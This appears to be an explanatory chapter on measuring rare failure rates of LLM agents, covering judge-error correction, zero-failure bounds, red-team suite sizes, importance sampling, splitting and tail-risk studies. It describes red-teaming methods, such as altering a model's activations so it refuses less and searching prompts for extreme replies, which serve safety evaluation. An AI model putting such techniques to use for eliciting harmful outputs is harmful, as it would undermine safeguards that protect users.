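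[ r(1 − r)/n + f² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − f)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of runs that only the judge marks, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failed and good runs in the human-labelled sample.

Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 runs of the refund agent. People label another 200 runs and find 10 failures and 190 good runs. The judge flags 9 of those failures and 2 of the good runs. The corrected failure rate is 5.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. If Se and Sp were known exactly, the interval would extend 1.7 percentage points to each side instead of 2.5. With unlimited judged runs but the same 200 labels, it would still extend 1.9 points.

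The 200 labels can also be used without the judge. They include 190 passes, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate is 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. This is about a quarter wider than the corrected interval, but it is sound, whereas the corrected one relies on a normal approximation and a sensitivity estimated from ten failures. A sound version of the correction could combine the worst cases of three Clopper–Pearson intervals, for r, Se and Sp, each at 98.3 per cent confidence. For these data, the resulting interval for the failure rate would be 0 to about 16 per cent.

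Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they estimated the win rate of each of six models. In each of 100 repetitions, they estimated the judge's error rates from a random tenth of the human votes and tested the result on the rest. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 95 to 99 per cent of repetitions, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

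They also asked when a judge is worth using, given that the same people could label test cases instead. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

To answer a yes-or-no question like the manager's, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the threshold instead of the estimate in *Noisy but Valid*. If the shop accepts failures in at most 10 per cent of runs, the judge in the example would flag about 9.9 per cent of runs from an agent exactly at that limit. Allowing for uncertainty lowers the cut-off to 7.5 per cent, so the agent passes with 6 per cent flagged. Not knowing the judge's error rates reduces the test's statistical power, a loss that Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap". The loss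 was noticeable for every practical method in their simulations with 100 human labels. Their cut-off also uses a normal approximation, which is doubtful when the human sample contains only ten failures.

Sometimes an analyst knows limits for a checker's error rates but not the rates themselves. If the checker catches at least 80 per cent of bad runs and flags at most 2 per cent of good ones, a reported failure rate of 6 per cent means a true rate between 4.1 and 7.5 per cent, before sampling error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines such limits with human and judge labels. Daca and colleagues' method of stopping endless simulations sometimes wrongly reports that a run will never reach its goal, so they also use a limit, adjusting the hypothesis test for the largest possible share of such errors.

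### A judge calibrated on another agent

The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid if the human-labelled sample contains a larger share of failures than the test runs, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those rates can depend on which agent produced the output, so rates measured on one version of an agent may not hold for a new version.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The judge's Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In the judge's raw marks, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates increased the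 deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected deficit was 21.8 points.

The correction made matters worse because it divides by Se + Sp − 1. When that number is small, the division magnifies the error caused by any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates.

Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. PPI++ starts with the failure rate in a human-labelled sample of the agent's own runs, then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's failure rates on the large set and on the labelled sample. If the judge is poor, the multiple is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the biology comparison, PPI++ put Gemma ahead under both judges, though by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8. A shop that uses PPI++ needs new labels for each version of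 its agent.

### Rare failures

When failures are very rare, the correction is unreliable even if the judge is good and its error rates are stable. In the example with f = 0.1 per cent, the judge flags 1.09 per cent of all runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good runs. The estimate of f depends on the small difference between these two rates.

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is known to be 90 per cent and people label 200 good runs to estimate its specificity. If the judge wrongly flags two of those runs, the corrected failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which is the true rate. If it flags one, the estimate is 0.66 per cent. If it flags three or more, which happens about a third of the time, the estimate is negative.

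To estimate f to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 48,000 good runs, even with an unlimited number of judged runs. The interval would still span 0 to 0.2 per cent. If they instead labelled 48,000 random runs and ignored the judge, they could estimate f to within about 0.03 percentage points.

The judge is more useful here for finding failures than for counting them. In the table, people would need to read only the 1,089 flagged traces to find 90 of the 100 failures. A second judge could shorten that list. If people read only the traces that both judges flagged, and the judges' errors were independent, the list would contain 81 real failures and about 10 false flags instead of 999. But judges built on similar LLMs probably make many of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

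Reading the flagged runs does not show how many failures the judge missed. The ten missed failures are among 98,911 unflagged runs, and a random sample of 1,000 of these has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one. The shop can plant failures by editing traces so that they break a rule, then count how many the judge catches. MagicSchool does something similar with a collection of severe failures that its judges should always flag. Planted failures measure the judge's sensitivity only to the extent that they resemble the failures the agent produces on its own.

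## What does a record without failures prove?

If the refund agent passes all of its test runs, the observed failure rate is 0. The failure probability f may still be above 0, because a test with few runs can easily miss a rare failure. How high f could be depends mainly on the number of runs.

### The zero-failure bound

If each run fails with probability f, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. As in the one-sided Clopper–Pearson method, the analyst rules out every f for which this probability is below α. The largest remaining f satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = α, so with confidence 1 − α,

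f ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

For large n, this limit is close to −ln(α)/n. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 2.996, so f is at most about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

| Upper bound on f | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion |

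A bound one-tenth as large takes ten times as many runs. That is still far fewer runs than the Okamoto bound requires, which is about 1.8 million for a half-width of 0.1 percentage points. But if each run takes a minute, 3 billion runs would occupy one copy of the agent for 5,700 years, or 10,000 copies for about seven months. The next section covers methods that need fewer runs for rare failures.

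*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million on the failure rate of language models that never failed on questions generated from a template. A one-sided bound that low, at 95 per cent confidence, requires about 565,000 runs without a failure.

The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it catches only 60 per cent of them, a record with no flagged runs gives a bound of about 5/n instead of 3/n.

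### Clean red-team suites

Red-team testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, often with a fixed suite of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the zero-failure bound to eight public suites. If a model responds harmfully to 0.1 per cent of prompts, a suite the size of StrongREJECT (313 prompts) has a 73.1 per cent chance of eliciting no harmful responses. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites has 2,100.

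Kaur calls this chance the false-certification probability. The name fits only if someone takes the clean result as proof that the harm rate is below 0.1 per cent. The correct upper bound for 313 clean prompts is 0.95 per cent, and this model's harm rate is within it. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, bounds the rate at 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14 per cent, or one in 701.

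Kaur also argues that such suites are still useful. For a harm rate of 1 per cent, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5 per cent, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

Kaur also compares how strongly different test results distinguish between one harm rate and another half as high. For 520 prompts and rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, a result with no harmful replies provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with exactly one. The paper's abstract describes this as the clean result outweighing the failure, but at these rates both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1 per cent rate would give about five harmful replies in 520. At 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a result with one harmful reply favours the higher rate and provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result. One reproducible example is enough to show that a model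 can produce a certain output, a possibility that a clean suite does not rule out.

Calculating any of these bounds requires the number of independent runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. One developer had counted repeated runs on a single task, and another had counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply be used as n in the formula. A reported "0%" gives no bound without the number of runs, and rounding may hide failures, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0 per cent.

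### Which tasks the bound covers

Like p, the bound on f applies to only one task distribution. A fault that affects a tiny share of test tasks may affect almost all tasks in deployment. As Kaur points out, a test record without failures therefore puts no bound on the failure rate in deployment unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the two distributions.

A hand-picked suite is not a random sample, but if the agent makes one independent run on each task, the zero-failure bound still applies to its average failure probability over exactly those tasks. To see why, let fᵢ be the agent's failure probability on task i, and f̄ the average of these probabilities over the n tasks. The probability of no failures is the product of the factors (1 − fᵢ), which is never larger than (1 − f̄)ⁿ.

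The makers of an adversarial suite choose tasks that tend to provoke failures. The suite's f̄ may well be higher than the failure rate among ordinary customers, and if so, a clean result is encouraging. However, real attackers may use tricks that the suite lacks. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. Those queries come mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the suites resemble real attacks. The suite with 2,100 items is a multiple-choice test, and its makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords.

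When a human attacker adapts each prompt to the previous reply, the attempts are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. How much an unsuccessful campaign proves depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90 and 10 per cent, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they are 90 and 85 per cent, it cuts the odds by only a third. To measure the success rate against an unsafe model, testers need a model that they know to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

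### After one failure

If one of 299 runs fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on f rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to establish a bound of 1 per cent, and a test that allows two needs 628. The analyst has to choose beforehand how many runs to do and how many failures to permit, for the reasons given in the section on stopping early. A single failure also proves that f is above 0, which matters if the requirement is that something must never happen.

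The simplest test plan requires a set number of runs without a failure and rejects the system at the first failure. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes such a test for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The aim was 99 per cent confidence that the software would fail on at most one demand in 1,000, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure.

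Stopping at the first failure rejects bad systems quickly. One that fails on 5 per cent of demands is rejected after about 20 demands on average. But the plan also rejects most systems that meet the requirement. Software that fails once in 2,000 demands, half the permitted rate, has only a 10 per cent chance of passing. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 90,000 demands.

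Allowing some failures gives an agent that meets the limit a better chance of passing, but the test needs more runs. Suppose the refund agent fails in 0.5 per cent of runs and the limit is 1 per cent. It has a 22 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 runs that permits no failures, but a 57 per cent chance of passing one of about 1,050 runs that permits five.

### Fixing the fault and testing again

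After a failure, developers usually fix the fault and rerun the same tasks. If the agent now passes them all, the zero-failure bound no longer applies, because the developers changed the agent to pass those tasks.

Suppose the agent has 200 faults, each causing failure on a different 0.01 per cent of tasks, so that f is 2 per cent. A sample of 299 tasks exposes about six of them. After the developers fix those six, the agent passes the same 299 tasks, and the formula gives an upper bound of 1 per cent, although the true failure probability is 1.94 per cent.

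Drawing fresh tasks removes this problem, but an agent that can retake the test often enough will pass by luck. If f is 1 per cent and none of the fixes lowers it, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one 299-run test and a 51 per cent chance of passing at least one of 14.

Littlewood and Wright therefore keep earlier failures in the calculation. With a uniform prior, the reactor software passes after 4,602 demands without a failure, or after 6,635 demands in total if one of them fails. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software has to handle another 5,635 without a failure, which is more than the original test required.

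They prefer to require a stated probability that a set number of further demands will all succeed. For a probability of about 99 per cent over the next 46 demands, the software again needs 4,602 demands without a failure at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the second test must be slightly longer than the first.

Littlewood and Wright don't assume that the repair lowered f, because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to it. They admit that their method isn't cautious enough, since it ignores the possibility that a repair introduces a worse fault. This matters especially for LLM agents, because a new sentence in the instructions can change an agent's behaviour on every task.

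### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* what testing can show about software with extreme safety requirements. Their best-known example is a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in civil aircraft.

They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with a flat prior over all rates. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

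t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a test without failures, the chance that the system will run for as long again without failing is one half, however long the test was. Even odds of another billion hours without a failure therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Counting runs instead of hours gives almost the same result. With a uniform prior, 1,000 runs without a failure give about even odds that the next 1,000 will also have none.

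Repairing faults as testing finds them improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe a test of a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Nearly twelve times as much testing brought less than a fourfold improvement, because frequent faults tend to appear first and later repairs remove rarer ones.

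*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, makes a similar argument. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. The paper also describes an exception, a system that receives only one input a month in service. If testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days.

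The limit therefore depends on how many independent trials testers can run. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the main doubt is then whether the test environment and the checker are correct. They also rejected others' claims that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

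### How much the prior must carry

Evidence can also come from outside testing. Developers may have used a method with a good record or proved that parts of the design are correct, and a Bayesian analyst can include this in the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong this prior would have to be. Suppose the software must have a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. In one of their examples, the observer has to start with a 46 per cent belief that the software will last a million hours, and the test raises this by only four percentage points.

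A weaker prior belief than the one in their example can be enough. The belief after the test that the software will survive a million hours is almost exactly the prior probability of surviving that long divided by the prior probability of passing the test. An observer who gave the software only even odds of passing would need a prior belief of 25 per cent to reach 50 per cent after the test. But a system that fails on average once in 10,000 hours would also pass a 1,000-hour test about 90 per cent of the time, so any confidence that the software will last a million hours rather than 10,000 has to come mostly from the prior.

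The same calculation works for the refund agent. Suppose the agent either never fails or has a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs. To be 95 per cent sure after 1,000 clean runs that the fault is absent, the shop must have been 94.5 per cent sure beforehand. If the possible fault instead appeared once in 100 runs, the shop would have needed to be only 0.08 per cent sure beforehand.

An initial belief of 94.5 per cent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a development method that succeeded in all ten earlier projects has a probability of only 11/12, or about 92 per cent, of succeeding again, and this assumes the new project is like the old ones. A proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the system in use.

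An analyst who can defend only a few statements about the prior can use the most pessimistic prior that agrees with them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) replaced the uniform prior in the reactor example with probabilities for three ranges of f. This raised the number of clean demands required from 4,602 to between about 39,000 and 52,000. For some choices of the ranges, a single failure made the requirement impossible to meet, however many clean demands followed. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), more clean runs can even lower a cautious assessor's confidence if runs may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak.

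Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. British nuclear power guidelines at the time did not let operators assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection. The shop could make its payment system refuse any refund without a recorded identity check. People can examine such a rule line by line, and it would block unverified refunds even when the agent makes a mistake.

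## How can a rare failure be estimated without waiting for it?

A clean record only limits how large f can be. To estimate f itself, an analyst has to see some failures. If f is small, the failure rate observed in n independent runs has a standard deviation of about √(f/n). Dividing this by f gives the relative error,

1/√(nf).

The expected number of failures in n runs is nf. Getting the relative error down to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100/f runs. If the refund agent fails once in 10,000 runs, the shop needs about a million runs. At a minute per run, one copy of the agent would take almost two years to finish them.

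Two older simulation techniques produce failures sooner. Importance sampling changes the process so that failures become common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Importance splitting doesn't change the process, but starts new runs from points where earlier runs had already come partway to a failure.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the payment service times out in 0.1 per cent of the refund agent's runs. In 10 per cent of the runs that time out, the agent makes the refund but never tells the customer. If the agent never fails in any other way, f is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001.

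The shop controls the dummy payment system in its test environment, so it can make that system time out in half of all runs. It then weights each run by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the run's trace under the real process divided by its probability under the changed one.

| | Real probability | Changed probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| No timeout | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

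Let zᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, and let wᵢ be its weight. The estimate is

f̂ = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ) / n.

In 2,000 runs, the service times out about 1,000 times and the agent fails about 100 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated failure rate f̂ is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 0.0001. The relative error is just under 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need a million runs to match it.

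With a single random event, the shop could have got the same answer by multiplying 0.001 by the failure rate after a timeout. The weights become useful when a run contains many random events, because the run's weight is then the product of their ratios.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the changed process can produce every failing trace that the real one can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the agent also fails in 0.01 per cent of runs without a timeout, which the shop has not foreseen. The true f is about 0.0002. There is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 runs without a timeout contain no such failure. In that case the estimate is about 0.0001, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 10 per cent. If one such failure occurs, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 0.0011, more than five times the true value.

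If all 1,000 runs without a timeout pass, a sound upper bound on the failure probability in such runs is still 0.3 per cent, 30 times the estimate. The shop has used importance sampling to measure the failure it thought of, but the bound on all failures together is no tighter than 1,000 ordinary runs would give. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that rare-event methods typically report a single estimate, or an interval that is reliable only for very large samples. They add that sound intervals can be computed when the weights have a known maximum.

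### The cross-entropy method

The shop chose a timeout probability of 0.5 by guesswork. In theory, the best changed process would produce only failing traces, in the same proportions as the real process does. Every weight would then equal f, and one run would give the exact answer. But constructing this process requires already knowing which traces fail and how likely they are.

The cross-entropy method looks for the closest approximation within a family of processes that the analyst can run. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

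1. Choose a first changed process that produces at least some failures.
2. Run it, and keep the failing runs with their weights.
3. Choose the settings under which these weighted failures would have been most likely.
4. Repeat with the new settings until they stop changing, then draw a fresh sample for the estimate.

In the third step, the new probability of an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a timeout, is the total weight of the failing runs in which it happened divided by the total weight of all failing runs.

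The method can miss kinds of failure that did not appear in its pilot runs. If all 100 failures in the pilot followed a timeout, the method sets the new timeout probability to 1. Failures without a timeout can then never occur, and the estimate stays at 0.0001 however many runs the shop adds. If the shop had known about both kinds of failure, which are equally common in the example, the method would have set the timeout probability to 0.5. Analysts can reduce this problem by keeping every probability away from 0 and 1.

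Ray and Thakkar note that statistical model checking has adopted both importance sampling and the cross-entropy method. The combination suits simulation models whose randomness comes from a few distributions with known formulas, such as those describing how often each sensor in a car fails, because the weights are then easy to compute. If a failure is too rare to check the estimate by plain sampling, confidence in the estimate depends on the theory and on the choice of the changed process.

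### Importance splitting

Many failures develop in stages. Suppose an unreported refund by the agent always goes through three of them:

- the payment service returns an error after the agent has requested a refund (5 per cent of runs);
- the agent requests the refund again without checking whether the first request went through (5 per cent of the runs with an error);
- the agent closes the case without telling the customer (5 per cent of the runs with a repeated request).

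The failure probability is the product of these conditional probabilities:

f = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125.

Splitting estimates each factor separately. The shop starts 5,700 runs from the beginning and stops each one as soon as it reaches the payment error or ends. About 285 reach the error, and the shop saves their states. It then starts 5,700 partial runs from the saved states, about 20 from each. In about 285 of these the agent repeats its request, and the shop saves those states too. It starts a third batch of 5,700 from them, and about 285 end in failure. The shop multiplies the three observed shares to estimate f.

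For a small error, the squared relative errors of the factors add up. With n partial runs per level, the total is

3 × (1 − 0.05) / (0.05n) = 57/n.

With n = 5,700, this is 0.01, so the relative error is 10 per cent. The shop makes 17,100 partial runs in all, whereas plain sampling would take about 800,000 full runs.

This calculation assumes the ideal case, in which all states saved at one level are equally likely to lead to the next. In practice, the agent may be much more likely to repeat its request if the customer is impatient. The 20 restarts from one state are then correlated, like repeated runs on one task. With a correlation of 0.1, the second and third levels each contribute almost three times as much variance, and the relative error rises from 10 to about 15 per cent.

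When a requirement has no natural stages, the analyst can use a score that measures how close a run is to failure. An adaptive version of the method sets the levels as it goes, for example by keeping the highest-scoring tenth of the runs at each step.

### What an agent makes harder

In the payment example, the shop doesn't need access to the LLM's token probabilities. Given the same preceding text, the LLM behaves identically in the real and the changed process, so its probabilities cancel out of the weight. They also cancel if the shop changes the mix of tasks. If disputed charges make up 10 per cent of real cases and 50 per cent of test cases, a test run on a dispute has a weight of 0.2 and any other run a weight of 1.8. A shop that reaches the LLM only through a paid interface can therefore use importance sampling, provided it knows the real frequencies.

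If the agent's failures come from its own unlikely choices, the shop has to change the LLM, for example with instructions that make it careless. To compute the weight, the shop then needs the probability of every token in the trace under both the original and the changed LLM. An interface that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities.

Even with full access, the weights become very uneven over long traces because each is a product of one ratio per token. A common rule of thumb estimates how many ordinary runs a weighted sample is equivalent to by dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight. Suppose a mild change to the LLM raises the average squared weight by 1 per cent per token. It grows to 2.7 after 100 tokens, which is tolerable, but to about 440 million after 2,000 tokens, a length that an agent's run can easily exceed. The estimate then depends on rare runs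 with enormous weights, and a typical sample contains none of them. The usual remedy is to change the LLM only at a few decisive points, such as the reply that follows a payment error.

Splitting avoids both problems because it needs neither token probabilities nor weights. Like nested probability operators, it requires the analyst to restart the agent from a saved conversation and database. However, the shop cannot take back an email or restore an outside website to its earlier state. A simulated customer also has to resume with the same intentions. Replacing outside services with simulated ones makes restarts possible, but the estimate then describes an agent working with the simulations. The restarted runs must also be able to differ, and all 20 will be identical if the software always picks the most likely token and the tools always respond the same way.

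Splitting also relies on the analyst's idea of how failures develop. An agent may refund the wrong customer in a single step, without a payment error beforehand. The analyst can count such a run as having passed all levels at once, which keeps the estimate correct on average. But if this happens in one run in 10,000, there is a 57 per cent chance that the first 5,700 runs contain no case of it. The later levels restart only from payment errors, so splitting is no better at finding this failure than plain sampling with 5,700 runs.

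### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on single replies from language models. In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and drew random inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Spanish word fragments. The rare event was the model assigning the highest probability to one particular token as the continuation.

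For each model and input distribution, the researchers made about 4.3 billion random draws to find the true probabilities of output tokens, and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 calls to the model. Two methods used importance sampling, with input distributions that made the target token more likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by extrapolation and then plain sampling.

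However, the methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which Wu and Hilton's measure of accuracy is undefined. They therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which someone who needs an estimate wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises this adjustment and uses a form of splitting with adaptive levels in the same setting. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that they studied single tokens, whereas the behaviours people worry about involve long texts or actions in the outside world.

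Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole replies to study how replies to a fixed prompt vary. Five open-weight models each answered every one of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT suite 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests when the software always picked the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of the requests when it gave 10,000 random replies to each.

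To estimate these probabilities with fewer replies, the researchers altered each model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They kept the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They used the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the point of the switch. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

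This evidence is good for probabilities around one in 1,000 and above. At one in 10,000, the 10,000 plain replies used for comparison contain one harmful reply on average, so they can hardly confirm an estimate. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion, far too low for the comparison to check. The judge's mistakes also matter. If it flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, there would be a 63 per cent chance of it flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies to a request.

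Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of failure. One of 25 rewrites of the request with the estimate of five in a trillion had an estimated probability of 0.15 per cent. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure probability over a task distribution. Their method needs access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single replies from models without separate reasoning steps. They give a formula for conversations, which multiplies the ratios for all turns, but long conversations would produce the degenerate weights described above.

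### Splitting on black-box models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting without access to the model's internals or a saved state. Its method, RareTrap, makes small changes to the prompt instead of restarting a half-finished reply. Each 40-token prompt is generated from a list of 200 random numbers, using the token vocabulary of a small auxiliary model. RareTrap keeps the 10% of prompts with the most severe replies, varies their underlying numbers, and accepts a variation only if its reply meets the current severity threshold.

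One of the two behaviours they studied was excessive length, usually defined as 20,000 tokens or more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, they estimated a probability of about 0.03 per cent from 3,700 replies. The relative error would be about 17 per cent even if the replies within each level were independent. Plain sampling would need roughly 100,000 replies to reach that precision, but the real saving is smaller because the varied prompts resemble one another. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, they estimated 1.3 per cent.

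Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four configurations with open-weight models and compared each average with plain sampling. All four averages fell within the Clopper–Pearson intervals from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

The estimates apply only to the artificial prompts. Using a different auxiliary model changed the prompt distribution and shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Claude's provider also blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues offer the results as reference values for comparing models and say they are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

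The same approach could work for agents if small changes to a task led gradually towards failure. It would not require restoring the state of any tools, because every run would start from the beginning. But reply length is an unusually convenient score, since a 5,000-token reply is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 500-token reply is. Closeness to failure may be harder to score for a workflow requirement, because a run in which the agent almost forgot to verify the customer may have the same trace as one in which it was never close to forgetting.

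### Extrapolating to deployment scale

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then receive 100 million in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour on the large set from the small one. They start with each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

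Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

A sample of 1,000 test queries provides almost no information about a region of F that only one query in a million reaches, so the forecast has to extrapolate from the highest observed values. Suppose that, of 1,000 queries, 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, 10 above one in 100,000, and one above one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the threshold leaves a tenth as many queries. If this pattern continues, the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries will be about 1 per cent.

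This assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that no new failure mechanism appears further out in the tail, such as a rare file format that makes the model ignore its instructions. Jones and colleagues suggest testing how well each extreme-value distribution fits, checking whether the test set captures the tail, and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. They also suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability during deployment, when the forecast doesn't have to extrapolate as far. They argue that actively searching for bad behaviour can also mislead, because a search may find cases too rare to matter or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

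Estimating the elicitation probabilities is itself a rare-event problem. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that repeated sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed, hand-written reply instead. A model can express the same harmful content in many ways, so the probability of one reply can be far below the total probability of that content.

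Angell and colleagues replaced the substitute with their own estimates and tested the forecasts on 7,725 rewritten requests. They used 30 per cent of these as the test set, and their predictions for the rest were accurate. But this "deployment" set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and if they split the rewrites at random, as their description suggests, most original requests had versions in both sets. The result supports the estimates of elicitation probability, but it hardly tests a forecast for 1,000 times as many queries of a new kind.

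### Bounds from the tree of possible replies

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues object that the estimates by Wu and Hilton, Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues come without guarantees. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can still be far off, as the payment example showed. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt.

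One method treats the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial reply is the product of its token probabilities, which the model supplies. The method requires that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows, so once the checker flags a partial reply, all its continuations count as harmful too. Adding up the probabilities of the separate flagged branches gives a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful reply. The bound has no confidence level because it does not depend on chance, but it is valid only if the checker is right. A search procedure uses the model's internal activations to pick branches likely to be harmful. A poor search finds fewer harmful branches, so the bound is closer to zero but still valid.

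In the experiments with Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, each method could generate only 1,000 tokens per setting. Plain sampling found no harmful reply in any setting, so the Clopper–Pearson lower bound was always zero. The tree search found positive lower bounds, from about 10⁻³⁴ to about 10⁻⁶, in all but two settings.

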